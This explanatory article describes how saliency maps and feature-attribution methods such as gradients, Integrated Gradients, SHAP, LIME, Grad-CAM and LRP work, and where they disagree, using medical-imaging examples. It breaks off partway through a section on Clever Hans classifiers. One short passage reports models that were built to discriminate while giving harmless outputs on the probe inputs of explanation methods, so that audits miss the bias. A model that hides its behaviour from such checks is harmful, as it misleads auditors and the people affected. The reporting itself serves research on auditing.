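# Saliency maps and feature attribution: what they show about how a model reaches its decisions

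## What a saliency map is and what people hope to learn from it

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over a machine-learning model's input to show which parts mattered to the model's output. A program scores each part of the input for importance, a process called feature attribution, and shows the high-scoring parts in warm colours. Feature attribution also works on text and tables of measurements, where the result may be shaded words or a ranked list. In radiology, saliency maps are the most widely used way of explaining a model, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists. The review cites a count in which 179 of 490 radiology studies of deep learning from January 2016 to January 2021 included some method of explanation.

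In the project behind *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, researchers trained a prototype to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays and then computed a heatmap for one COVID-19 patient's X-ray. The heatmap was bright over a letter R at the upper left, which radiographers add to mark the patient's right side. A doctor would look for the disease in the lungs. The researchers could only guess why the letter was associated with the diagnosis. Newer X-ray machines may include it more often, or hospitals in a badly hit region may have had machines that add it automatically. COVID-19 patients also often lie face down, which makes it more practical to fix the letter to the detector. If any of these guesses is right, the letter would help predict the diagnosis in that collection of images but could be useless in another hospital.

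People would naturally take such a heatmap as evidence that the model gets its answers in the wrong way. They might likewise have been reassured by a map that was bright over the lungs. How well either map supports such a conclusion depends on what kind of system the model is and what the scores measure.

### Classifiers, features and explanations of one output

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each of a set of labels, for example "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers collect examples with known labels instead of writing the classifier's rule by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs closely match those labels. Finally, the developers test the model on examples they held back from training.

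Each separate part of the input is a feature. In an X-ray a feature is a pixel or a region, in a sentence it is a word, and in a hospital record it is an entry such as the patient's age or a laboratory value. (Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use the same word for patterns that a network represents internally. In feature attribution it means a part of the input.)

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. The pneumonia detector in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) takes X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and has 6,963,081 parameters. Anyone with the file can print these numbers, but no one can tell from reading them why a particular X-ray got a high score. The other reason is that people specify how such a network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and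 colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A model is opaque when people cannot follow its route from input to output by inspecting it. A scoring sheet that adds two points for fever and one for a cough would be readable, because a doctor can do the sum.

A saliency map is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure computes it for an existing model. Computing the map does not affect the model's output, and nothing in the model's training forces the map to agree with the model.

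Most saliency maps also explain only one output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. A global attribution would give age a single importance score for the whole model, while a local one would give it a different score for each patient. A heatmap over one X-ray is local in this sense, so it may be right about that X-ray but a poor guide to others. Joseph Janizek, who worked on a study of COVID-19 classifiers, said in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems "only become clear once you look at many images."

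### What a bright region may be taken to support

People draw at least three conclusions from a bright region, often in one glance, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest conclusion people draw from a saliency map is that the output is sensitive to the highlighted region, so changing the region changes the output. This is a claim about the model alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat every heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others. Researchers can test such a claim by erasing or altering the highlighted part and observing how the model responds. When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped side markers between X-rays, the output changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. An experiment like this,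 which compares a chosen change with a control change, is called an intervention test. A saliency map does not replace it. Some methods compute how the output responds to very small changes in the input, while others mask whole regions, so two methods can draw different maps for the same output.

A stronger conclusion is that the region carries information about the true label, meaning that among real patients, what appears in that part of the image is associated with having the disease. This does not follow from the model's sensitivity to the region, because even a well-trained model can use a feature that carries no information about the label by itself. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure differs between age groups, so the same reading may be high for a person of 25 and ordinary for a person of 80. A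 good model will therefore use age to interpret the reading, and an attribution method may give age a high score, even though age alone does not help predict who is ill. A feature like this, which helps a model cancel noise in another feature, is called a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list popular attribution methods that give importance to suppressors, and they suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs.

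The boldest conclusion, that the model reasons about what a person sees in the bright region, can be false even when the output is sensitive to that region and the region carries information about the label. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by putting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues noted that such tubes often appear in X-rays labeled with the condition. A classifier may therefore learn to detect the tube, which is obvious, instead of the collapse, which can be subtle. A heatmap that was bright over that side of the chest would look right to a radiologist in either case. A classifier that relied on the tube could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients arrive without tubes.

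The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She wrote that a map can show where in an image a network is looking without showing what the network does with what it finds there. To illustrate this, she put maps for two different labels of the same picture side by side, and they looked essentially the same. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she later wrote with colleagues, repeats that the maps highlight the pixels a prediction uses but don't show how it uses them. Barez and colleagues, who study the internal workings of networks, make the same distinction between which inputs matter and what the model computes from them.

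Much of the dispute over saliency maps is about whether evidence that a region affects the output also supports claims about the information in that region and the model's reasoning. How much someone must assume depends on what they want to conclude. A radiologist who is reassured by a heatmap over the lungs assumes that the lungs affected the output, that this part of the image bears on the diagnosis, and that the model responded to signs of disease there. Someone who is alarmed by a heatmap over the letter R needs to assume only that the letter affected the output. The letter is not a symptom, so it hardly matters what the model computes from it.

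A saliency map can also raise a false alarm. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The model may be using the attribute to predict performance at work or to remove the attribute's influence from the other measurements, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A side marker could in principle work the same way, if it identified the machine that took the image and the model used it to correct for that machine's brightness.

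### Shortcuts, faithfulness and plausibility

The letter R is a likely case of a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no dependable link to what the model is meant to detect. In a common example, most photographs of cows include grass, so a classifier can do well by responding to the grass. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) shows such a model labelling a cow on grass correctly but doing poorly with a cow in a house. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They add that psychologists and teachers know similar behaviour in animals and students.

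Some unwelcome cues are more informative than grass. Alex DeGrave described to the Allen School a system that judges from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely, because the disease is more common in older patients. DeGrave called the inference "not wrong per se", but a doctor who expects the system to assess only the lungs may count the patient's age twice.

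Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect. Suppose a man eats at a restaurant because it is next door to his flat. If he tells his friends this, his explanation is faithful. He could instead say that he had heard good things about the fish, which would be plausible whether or not it was true.

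The radiology review describes heatmaps that are faithful or plausible but not both. If a model depends on a scanner artefact and the map marks the artefact, the map is faithful but implausible. A map that marks the tumour but reflects little of what the model learned is plausible but unfaithful. The unfaithful map is more worrying because nobody can tell it by eye from a map that is both faithful and plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

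They also argue that people should not grade faithfulness by looking at explanations. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and human judges in fact measure plausibility. They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so always misses some of the model's behaviour. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task and a given kind of input.

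The definition has stayed fairly stable since then. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still treats faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the model's behaviour on a particular input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and each test is a proxy that relies on different assumptions.

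### What people want the maps for

Developers want to find faults before they release a model. If a saliency map repeatedly highlights a watermark or a hospital's label, they know where to look and can then repair the data or the model. Barez and colleagues think attribution is well suited to this sort of triage and first audit, but insufficient by itself to explain the model's internal computation.

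Doctors and other users want to check individual decisions. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method, gives the hypothetical example of a model that diagnoses flu. A display lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so that a doctor can decide whether to trust the diagnosis. Clinical practices that use AI to help read chest X-rays already use saliency maps as a quality check, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, which reports on a study where the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease.

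Scientists hope to learn something new about the world. If a disease depends on an unsuspected combination of genes, a model might pick up the combination from data where ordinary statistics would miss it, and an attribution method might then point to the genes. People also hope to find out what to change. A rejected applicant may learn from a bank's model that a higher salary would reverse the decision, and a hospital's model may seem to point to a drug. To be useful, the drug has to change what happens to the patient as well as the model's prediction.

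Companies must also satisfy regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to ensure the systems are transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the radiology review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this duty to August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and the Act's individual right to an explanation of a decision does not cover these devices.

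These uses require different information from the map. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs from a model needs to know only which features affect the output. Haufe and colleagues argue that finding faults, making discoveries and choosing what to change also require a highlighted feature to have some statistical link to the true label, and that current methods do not guarantee this.

Some researchers, including DeGrave and colleagues, nevertheless treat saliency maps as useful evidence, best combined with other tests, and want explanation methods applied before a model is used on patients. Others would judge an opaque model mainly by its outcomes, through trials in real use and external validation (testing on data from places or periods that did not supply its training data). Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build readable models instead of opaque ones.

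## How the maps are computed

Suppose a simple model scores how likely a patient is to have an infection. It gives 3 points for a fever and another 2 if the patient has a cough as well as the fever. If a is 1 for a patient with a fever, b is 1 for a patient with a cough, and each is otherwise 0, the model's output is f = 3a + 2ab. A patient with both symptoms gets 5 points and a patient with neither gets 0.

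A feature attribution for the patient with both symptoms gives one score to the fever and one to the cough. The fever alone accounts for 3 of the 5 points. The other 2 are added only when both symptoms are present, and the model contains no rule for dividing them, so each attribution method uses its own. An image classifier has far too many such interactions to list, and a heatmap doesn't show how the method handled them.

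### Input gradients

A gradient is a rate. It measures how much the output would change, per unit, if one feature changed very slightly and the others stayed the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to rank the pixels of a photograph. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so that the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

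S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here S is the network's score for one label, w holds one gradient for each pixel, and b is a constant. Backpropagation, which developers also use to work out how to adjust a network's parameters during training, produces all the gradients in a single backward pass, so the map takes little computation. Simonyan and colleagues then dropped the minus signs and, in colour images, kept the largest of each pixel's three values.

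Because these steps remove the signs, a bright pixel in the map could be one that would raise the score if it were brighter in the image, or one that would lower it. The researchers also used the network's raw score for the label instead of the final probability. For a related technique in the same paper, they explain that a label's probability can rise just because the scores of the other labels fall.

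For the patient with both symptoms, the gradient is 3 + 2b = 5 for the fever and 2a = 2 for the cough. These add up to 7, although the output is 5, because removing either symptom would also remove the 2 shared points, so they count towards both. Some programs multiply each gradient by the value of its feature, which makes no difference here because both values are 1. Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, so another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added.

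Gradients can also miss a feature entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then saturates, staying at 1 however much further x rises. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though the whole output depends on x having risen above 0. An image may likewise contain so much evidence for a label that slightly changing any one pixel makes almost no difference to the network's output. A gradient map would then be dark at the pixels that provide the evidence.

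### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by looking at more than one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for the features being absent. For images they suggested a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, collects the gradients on the way, and gives feature i the score

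IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, it averages the feature's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the score is 1.

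That score equals the whole change in the output because the scores from Integrated Gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which implies that the slopes along a path add up to the total change in the output. Completeness lets people treat the scores as shares of that change. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs −3%.

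A computer can't calculate gradients at infinitely many points, so it approximates the integral by adding them up at small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, developers need to use more steps.

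For the infection model, a and b both equal α at each point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradients there are 3 + 2α and 2α, which average 4 and 1, so the scores are (4, 1). Each symptom gets one of the 2 shared points because the fever and the cough increase at the same rate along this line. Other paths can divide those points differently. If the fever goes from 0 to 1 before the cough does, the scores are (3, 2), and in the opposite order they are (5, 0). All three results add up to 5, so completeness does not determine which to use.

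Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it always treats interchangeable features alike, and they proved that no other single path does so. Economists had already used the same formula to divide the cost of a project among its participants. Other researchers later found counterexamples to some of the original claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the theory with four sets of properties, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods. These proofs are a good reason to use the method for someone who needs those properties, but they don't show that its map is the only correct account of a decision.

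### Occlusion

A more direct approach is to cover part of the input and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The score of a patch is the drop in output:

score(patch) = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of the correct breed fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest response inside the network was to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so the feature that produces the strongest response does not necessarily have the most effect on the output.

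Occlusion requires no access to the model's internals, but the model must be run again for each position of the square. The user must also choose the size, colour and spacing of the squares. In the infection model, removing the fever takes the output from 5 to 0 and removing the cough takes it from 5 to 3, so the scores are (5, 2). These scores match the gradients only because this model's output changes at a constant rate when one symptom changes alone. In the saturated example, the gradient is 0, but replacing x = 2 with 0 gives an occlusion score of 1.

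### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion counted the 2 shared points twice because it removes each feature from an otherwise complete input. A method that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members avoids this. The members join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for what their arrival adds. A member's final share is the average of these credits over every possible order of arrival. In the infection model, fever adds 3 if it arrives first and 5 if it arrives second, so its share is 4. Cough adds nothing if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second, so its share is 1.

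For d features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S stands for each possible set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that has all four of the following properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. The rule takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Seven features have 128 subsets and 20 have more than a million, while an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. In 2017 Scott Lundberg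 and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods that adapts Shapley values to machine-learning models. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP computes them exactly and quickly, but only for models built from decision trees. People who apply SHAP to images usually group pixels into patches first to reduce the number of features.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions for the infection model, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give ½ to each, because changing either number alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the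 choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

Computing v(S) also requires choosing what replaces the missing features, because the model can't run with some of a patient's features missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe two common choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods. Interventional Shapley values replace the missing features with values from other patients, regardless of the features that are present. Conditional Shapley values use the model's average output among patients who share the features that are present.

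Interventional and conditional values can differ greatly when features are correlated. Suppose that half of all patients have both symptoms and half have neither. The average output is 2.5, and the output for a patient with both symptoms is 5, which leaves a difference of 2.5 points to explain. Interventional values assign 2 points to the fever and 0.5 to the cough. Conditional values assign 1.25 to each, because knowing that a patient has either symptom is enough to infer the other, and therefore the output. They would divide the credit equally even if the model ignored the cough. Conditional values are therefore closer to measuring how much a feature reveals about the output than how the model uses that feature.

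Researchers disagree about which to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values in almost all cases, because they think conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for applications in risk management, because interventional values depend on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, such as a fever without a cough in the example. Readers can't tell from the title "SHAP values" which of these quantities a chart shows.

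### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For an image, the program first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies with some patches switched off at random, runs the original model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original picture. Finally, it looks for a simple function g, usually a weighted sum of a few patches, that minimises

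Σ over z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many patches. The weights in g become the attribution scores.

The infection model has four on/off combinations, with outputs of 0 for neither symptom, 3 for the fever alone, 0 for the cough alone and 5 for both. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit is g = −0.5 + 4a + b, so the fever scores 4 and the cough scores 1. The fit is off by half a point for every patient. For example, it gives 4.5 instead of 5 for the patient with both symptoms. No weighted sum fits better overall, because a weighted sum can't include an extra amount for having both symptoms together.

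The scores also depend on how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original. If each missing symptom divides the weight by three, the same calculation gives (4.5, 1.5). As the weight falls more steeply, the scores approach (5, 2), which gradients and occlusion also give. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME whose weights are chosen so that it gives exactly the Shapley values when it uses every combination.

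A real input has too many combinations to try them all, and a different random sample may lead to a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this sort of uncertainty and warns users not to overlook it. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LIME can also suffer from saturation, because the altered copies may all stay on the flat part of the function.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

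Two popular methods depend on the layers inside a network, so they don't apply to a bare formula such as 3a + 2ab.

Grad-CAM works with convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use. Such a network passes an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a small grid, called a feature map, that records how strongly it responded at each position. Early layers detect edges and colours, and later ones respond to things such as a dog's face. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used the last convolutional layer because it represents fairly complex patterns while still recording where they are.

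The method first finds out how much each detector matters to the chosen label. It takes the gradient of the label's score with respect to every cell of the detector's map and averages these gradients into a single weight, αₖ. It then adds up the maps Aₖ and removes negative values:

αₖ = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ

heatmap = max(0, Σ over k of αₖAₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values to show only evidence for the label, and because regions with negative values probably belonged to other objects. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each covered the correct animal. Some finer-grained gradient methods produced nearly identical maps for the two labels.

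These heatmaps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer had a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the program enlarged to the size of the picture. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, each cell would cover a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth edges of the coloured area come from the enlargement and don't show where a small fracture or nodule begins. The scores also don't add up to the model's output.

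The averaging step can also hide a detector's effect. If a detector responds equally in two cells, but its response raises the label's score in one and lowers it by the same amount in the other, the two gradients cancel. The detector then gets a weight of 0 and adds nothing to the map in either cell. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying the response in each cell by that cell's gradient.

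Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron's share, which is called its relevance, goes to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σ over j of (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

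When contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, the formula produces very large relevance values. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, so the formula multiplies the neuron's relevance by 30 for one input and by −29 for the other. Practitioners therefore add a small constant to the sum or favour positive contributions, and they often use different rules in different layers. The resulting map depends on these rules as well as on the model.

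LRP can also give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. The formula above assigns the inputs (1.5, −0.5) for the network on the upper line and (2, −1) for the one on the lower line. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the difference as a defect, because training may produce either arrangement by chance. This seems right if the question is which inputs the output depends on, but someone who wants to know how a particular network calculates its output has less reason to object to the difference.

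### What stands for an absent feature

The attributions depend on the baseline, which so far has mostly been a patient with neither symptom. A doctor might prefer to compare the patient who has both symptoms with someone who has a cough but no fever, which is the baseline (0, 1). For the same model and patient, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients then both give (5, 0). The cough gets 0 because both patients have it.

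| Method | What the scores measure | Fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with each symptom | 5, 2 |
| Occlusion | How far the output falls when one symptom disappears | 5, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | What each symptom adds if both appear gradually together | 4, 1 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | What each symptom adds on average over both orders of arrival | 4, 1 |
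| LIME with equal weights | Each symptom's weight in the best simple sum | 4, 1 |
| Shapley values from (0, 1) | What separates this patient from one with only a cough | 5, 0 |

All of these rows are correct. A hospital can use occlusion to find out how much the output would fall if the fever went away, but not to divide the 5 points among the inputs.

The usual baseline for images is black, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommended because a black picture contains no objects and normally gets a score near zero. However, Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a pixel that is already black gets a score of exactly 0, however the model uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline could understate the importance of the dark gap around a collapsed lung, which a radiologist would look for. Sarpong and Commey consider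 a black baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average picture. They cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which changing from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

A blurred copy can be a poor baseline because it still shows large shapes and may still lead the model to the right label. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that a low score alone doesn't make an image a good baseline. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope may give it a score of zero for "elephant", but a map that used it as the baseline would partly describe the microscope.

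Replacing features also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a dog with a grey square over its face. If the label's probability falls, the square may have hidden evidence for a dog, or the model may respond unpredictably to large grey squares. Shapley values and LIME combine present and absent features in many ways, which in a hospital record may produce an 80-year-old with a newborn's weight. Integrated Gradients avoids such mixtures, but it passes through a series of very dark pictures that may also be unlike the training data. Tests that evaluate a heatmap by deleting the highlighted pixels have the same weakness.

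A dishonest developer could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but gave harmless outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations showed no discrimination. One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic, for example by having a second model paint a plausible background where the dog was. However, the explanation then also depends on the second model.

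### From pixels to words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Most attribution methods carry over with some adjustment:

- For gradients, a program computes one gradient for each number in a token's embedding and combines them into a single score, for instance by taking their overall size.
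- Integrated Gradients uses an embedding of zeros as the baseline. This doesn't correspond to any real word, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that it worked well, partly because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.
- Occlusion deletes a word or replaces it with a neutral marker. LIME and SHAP do the same with many combinations of words, which can leave ungrammatical fragments.
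- LRP passes the score back through the network's attention layers, which mix information between words, with special rules for those layers.
- Grad-CAM carries over least directly, because it needs a grid of positions. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to models that write captions, but the heatmap was over the picture, and it showed which regions mattered to the caption's words.

Attention weights control how much information the model mixes in from each word. People sometimes display them as if they were attribution scores, but a word can also influence the output in other ways.

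Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" got high scores when the network predicted a number, as expected. The name "charles" also got a high score when the network predicted a yes-or-no answer, apparently because of a coincidence in the training questions.

A model that writes whole paragraphs produces a sequence of tokens instead of a single number, so the user has to decide whether to explain one token, the probability of the whole answer or something else, such as whether the answer is correct. The user must also choose whether the features are tokens, sentences or entire documents. Methods that need hundreds of passes take a lot of computation on the largest models. Sarpong and Commey still list attribution for large language models as an open problem.

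### How much the methods disagree in practice

The infection model shows that methods can disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens on real data. They compared six methods (gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP) on models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For LIME and the other methods that use random samples, they took far more samples than usual or continued until the explanations stabilized, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

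The criminal records had only seven features, such as age and number of earlier offences, but for a neural network trained on them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on text. The researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest in a news item, and for most pairs of methods, the two lists had the same word in fewer than 10% of positions. This test is strict because two methods might choose the same words but order them differently. When order didn't count, the overlap between plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input was 61%.

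For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored patches of pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable, so differences in their order may not matter much, and comparing single pixels could make two heatmaps seem less alike than they would look to a person.

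For the criminal records, the methods also fell into groups. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. A likely reason, based on the formulas, is that only plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure a rate per unit. If age were recorded in months instead of years, the gradient for age would be one-twelfth as large, while the gradient multiplied by age would stay the same. Much of the disagreement is therefore to be expected, because the methods compute different things.

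Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used explanation methods in their own work. In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They often differed over how to handle the disagreement, but they clearly favoured certain methods. For example, they chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The researchers concluded that practitioners often rely on ad hoc rules of thumb and may be basing important decisions on misleading explanations.

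Sarpong and Commey think that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same definition of an absent feature, the same baseline, the same path and the same altered inputs. Their survey classifies methods by these four choices and a fifth, how a method such as LRP passes the score back through the network. They suggest checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and finally measuring the sampling error before treating a disagreement as real. This advice is sensible for researchers but less helpful to a doctor who sees only one heatmap, without a list of these choices.

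Their remedy is a ten-item checklist for any paper that reports attributions. Three items define the question: which model and which of its outputs the paper explains; what counts as a feature and how the scores became colours; and what the baseline was. Four describe the method: the definition of absence or the set of altered inputs; the path or sampling plan; the mathematical properties the method has and lacks; and the number of steps or samples and the remaining uncertainty. The last three cover evidence: whether the map changes when the model's parameters or training labels are randomised; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; and which known failures could affect the results.

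The question a saliency map answers depends on which output is chosen. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three questions: "Why Husky?", "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and "Why Dog?". A wet nose may count in favour of both breeds. With gradients or Integrated Gradients, a user can answer the contrastive question by subtracting the signed scores for Shih-tzu from those for Husky, which largely removes the nose from the map. Elisha and colleagues found that existing measures of faithfulness mostly cover only the plain question about a single label.

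Sarpong and Commey present their checklist as a proposal and don't test whether it leads to better decisions. It would at least expose some avoidable confusion. For example, a chest X-ray paper that followed it would have to disclose that it used a black baseline, and readers could then ask how that affected the attributions for the dark parts of the lungs.

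## The case that saliency maps are useful evidence

Attribution methods can give different scores for the same output, so no single map fully explains how a model reached it. Researchers who defend the maps accept this. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) wrote that an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that nobody could yet produce one. They use heatmaps for the more limited purpose of finding what to test. If a map highlights something that should be irrelevant, researchers can change that part of the input and rerun the model to see whether it affected the output.

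An imperfect saliency map can still help researchers choose which experiments to run. A 224-by-224 X-ray has 50,176 pixels, and nobody can test every change to every group of them. Researchers can use a map to decide where to start, and a false lead only means running another experiment. A map that misses a shortcut does more harm, because researchers then have no reason to test for it.

### The horse classifier

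Around 1900 a horse called Clever Hans became famous for seeming to do arithmetic when he was responding to cues from his owner. Researchers now use his name for models that get the right answers from the wrong cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a model when they compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of a picture. Both did very well on photographs of horses that they hadn't been trained on.

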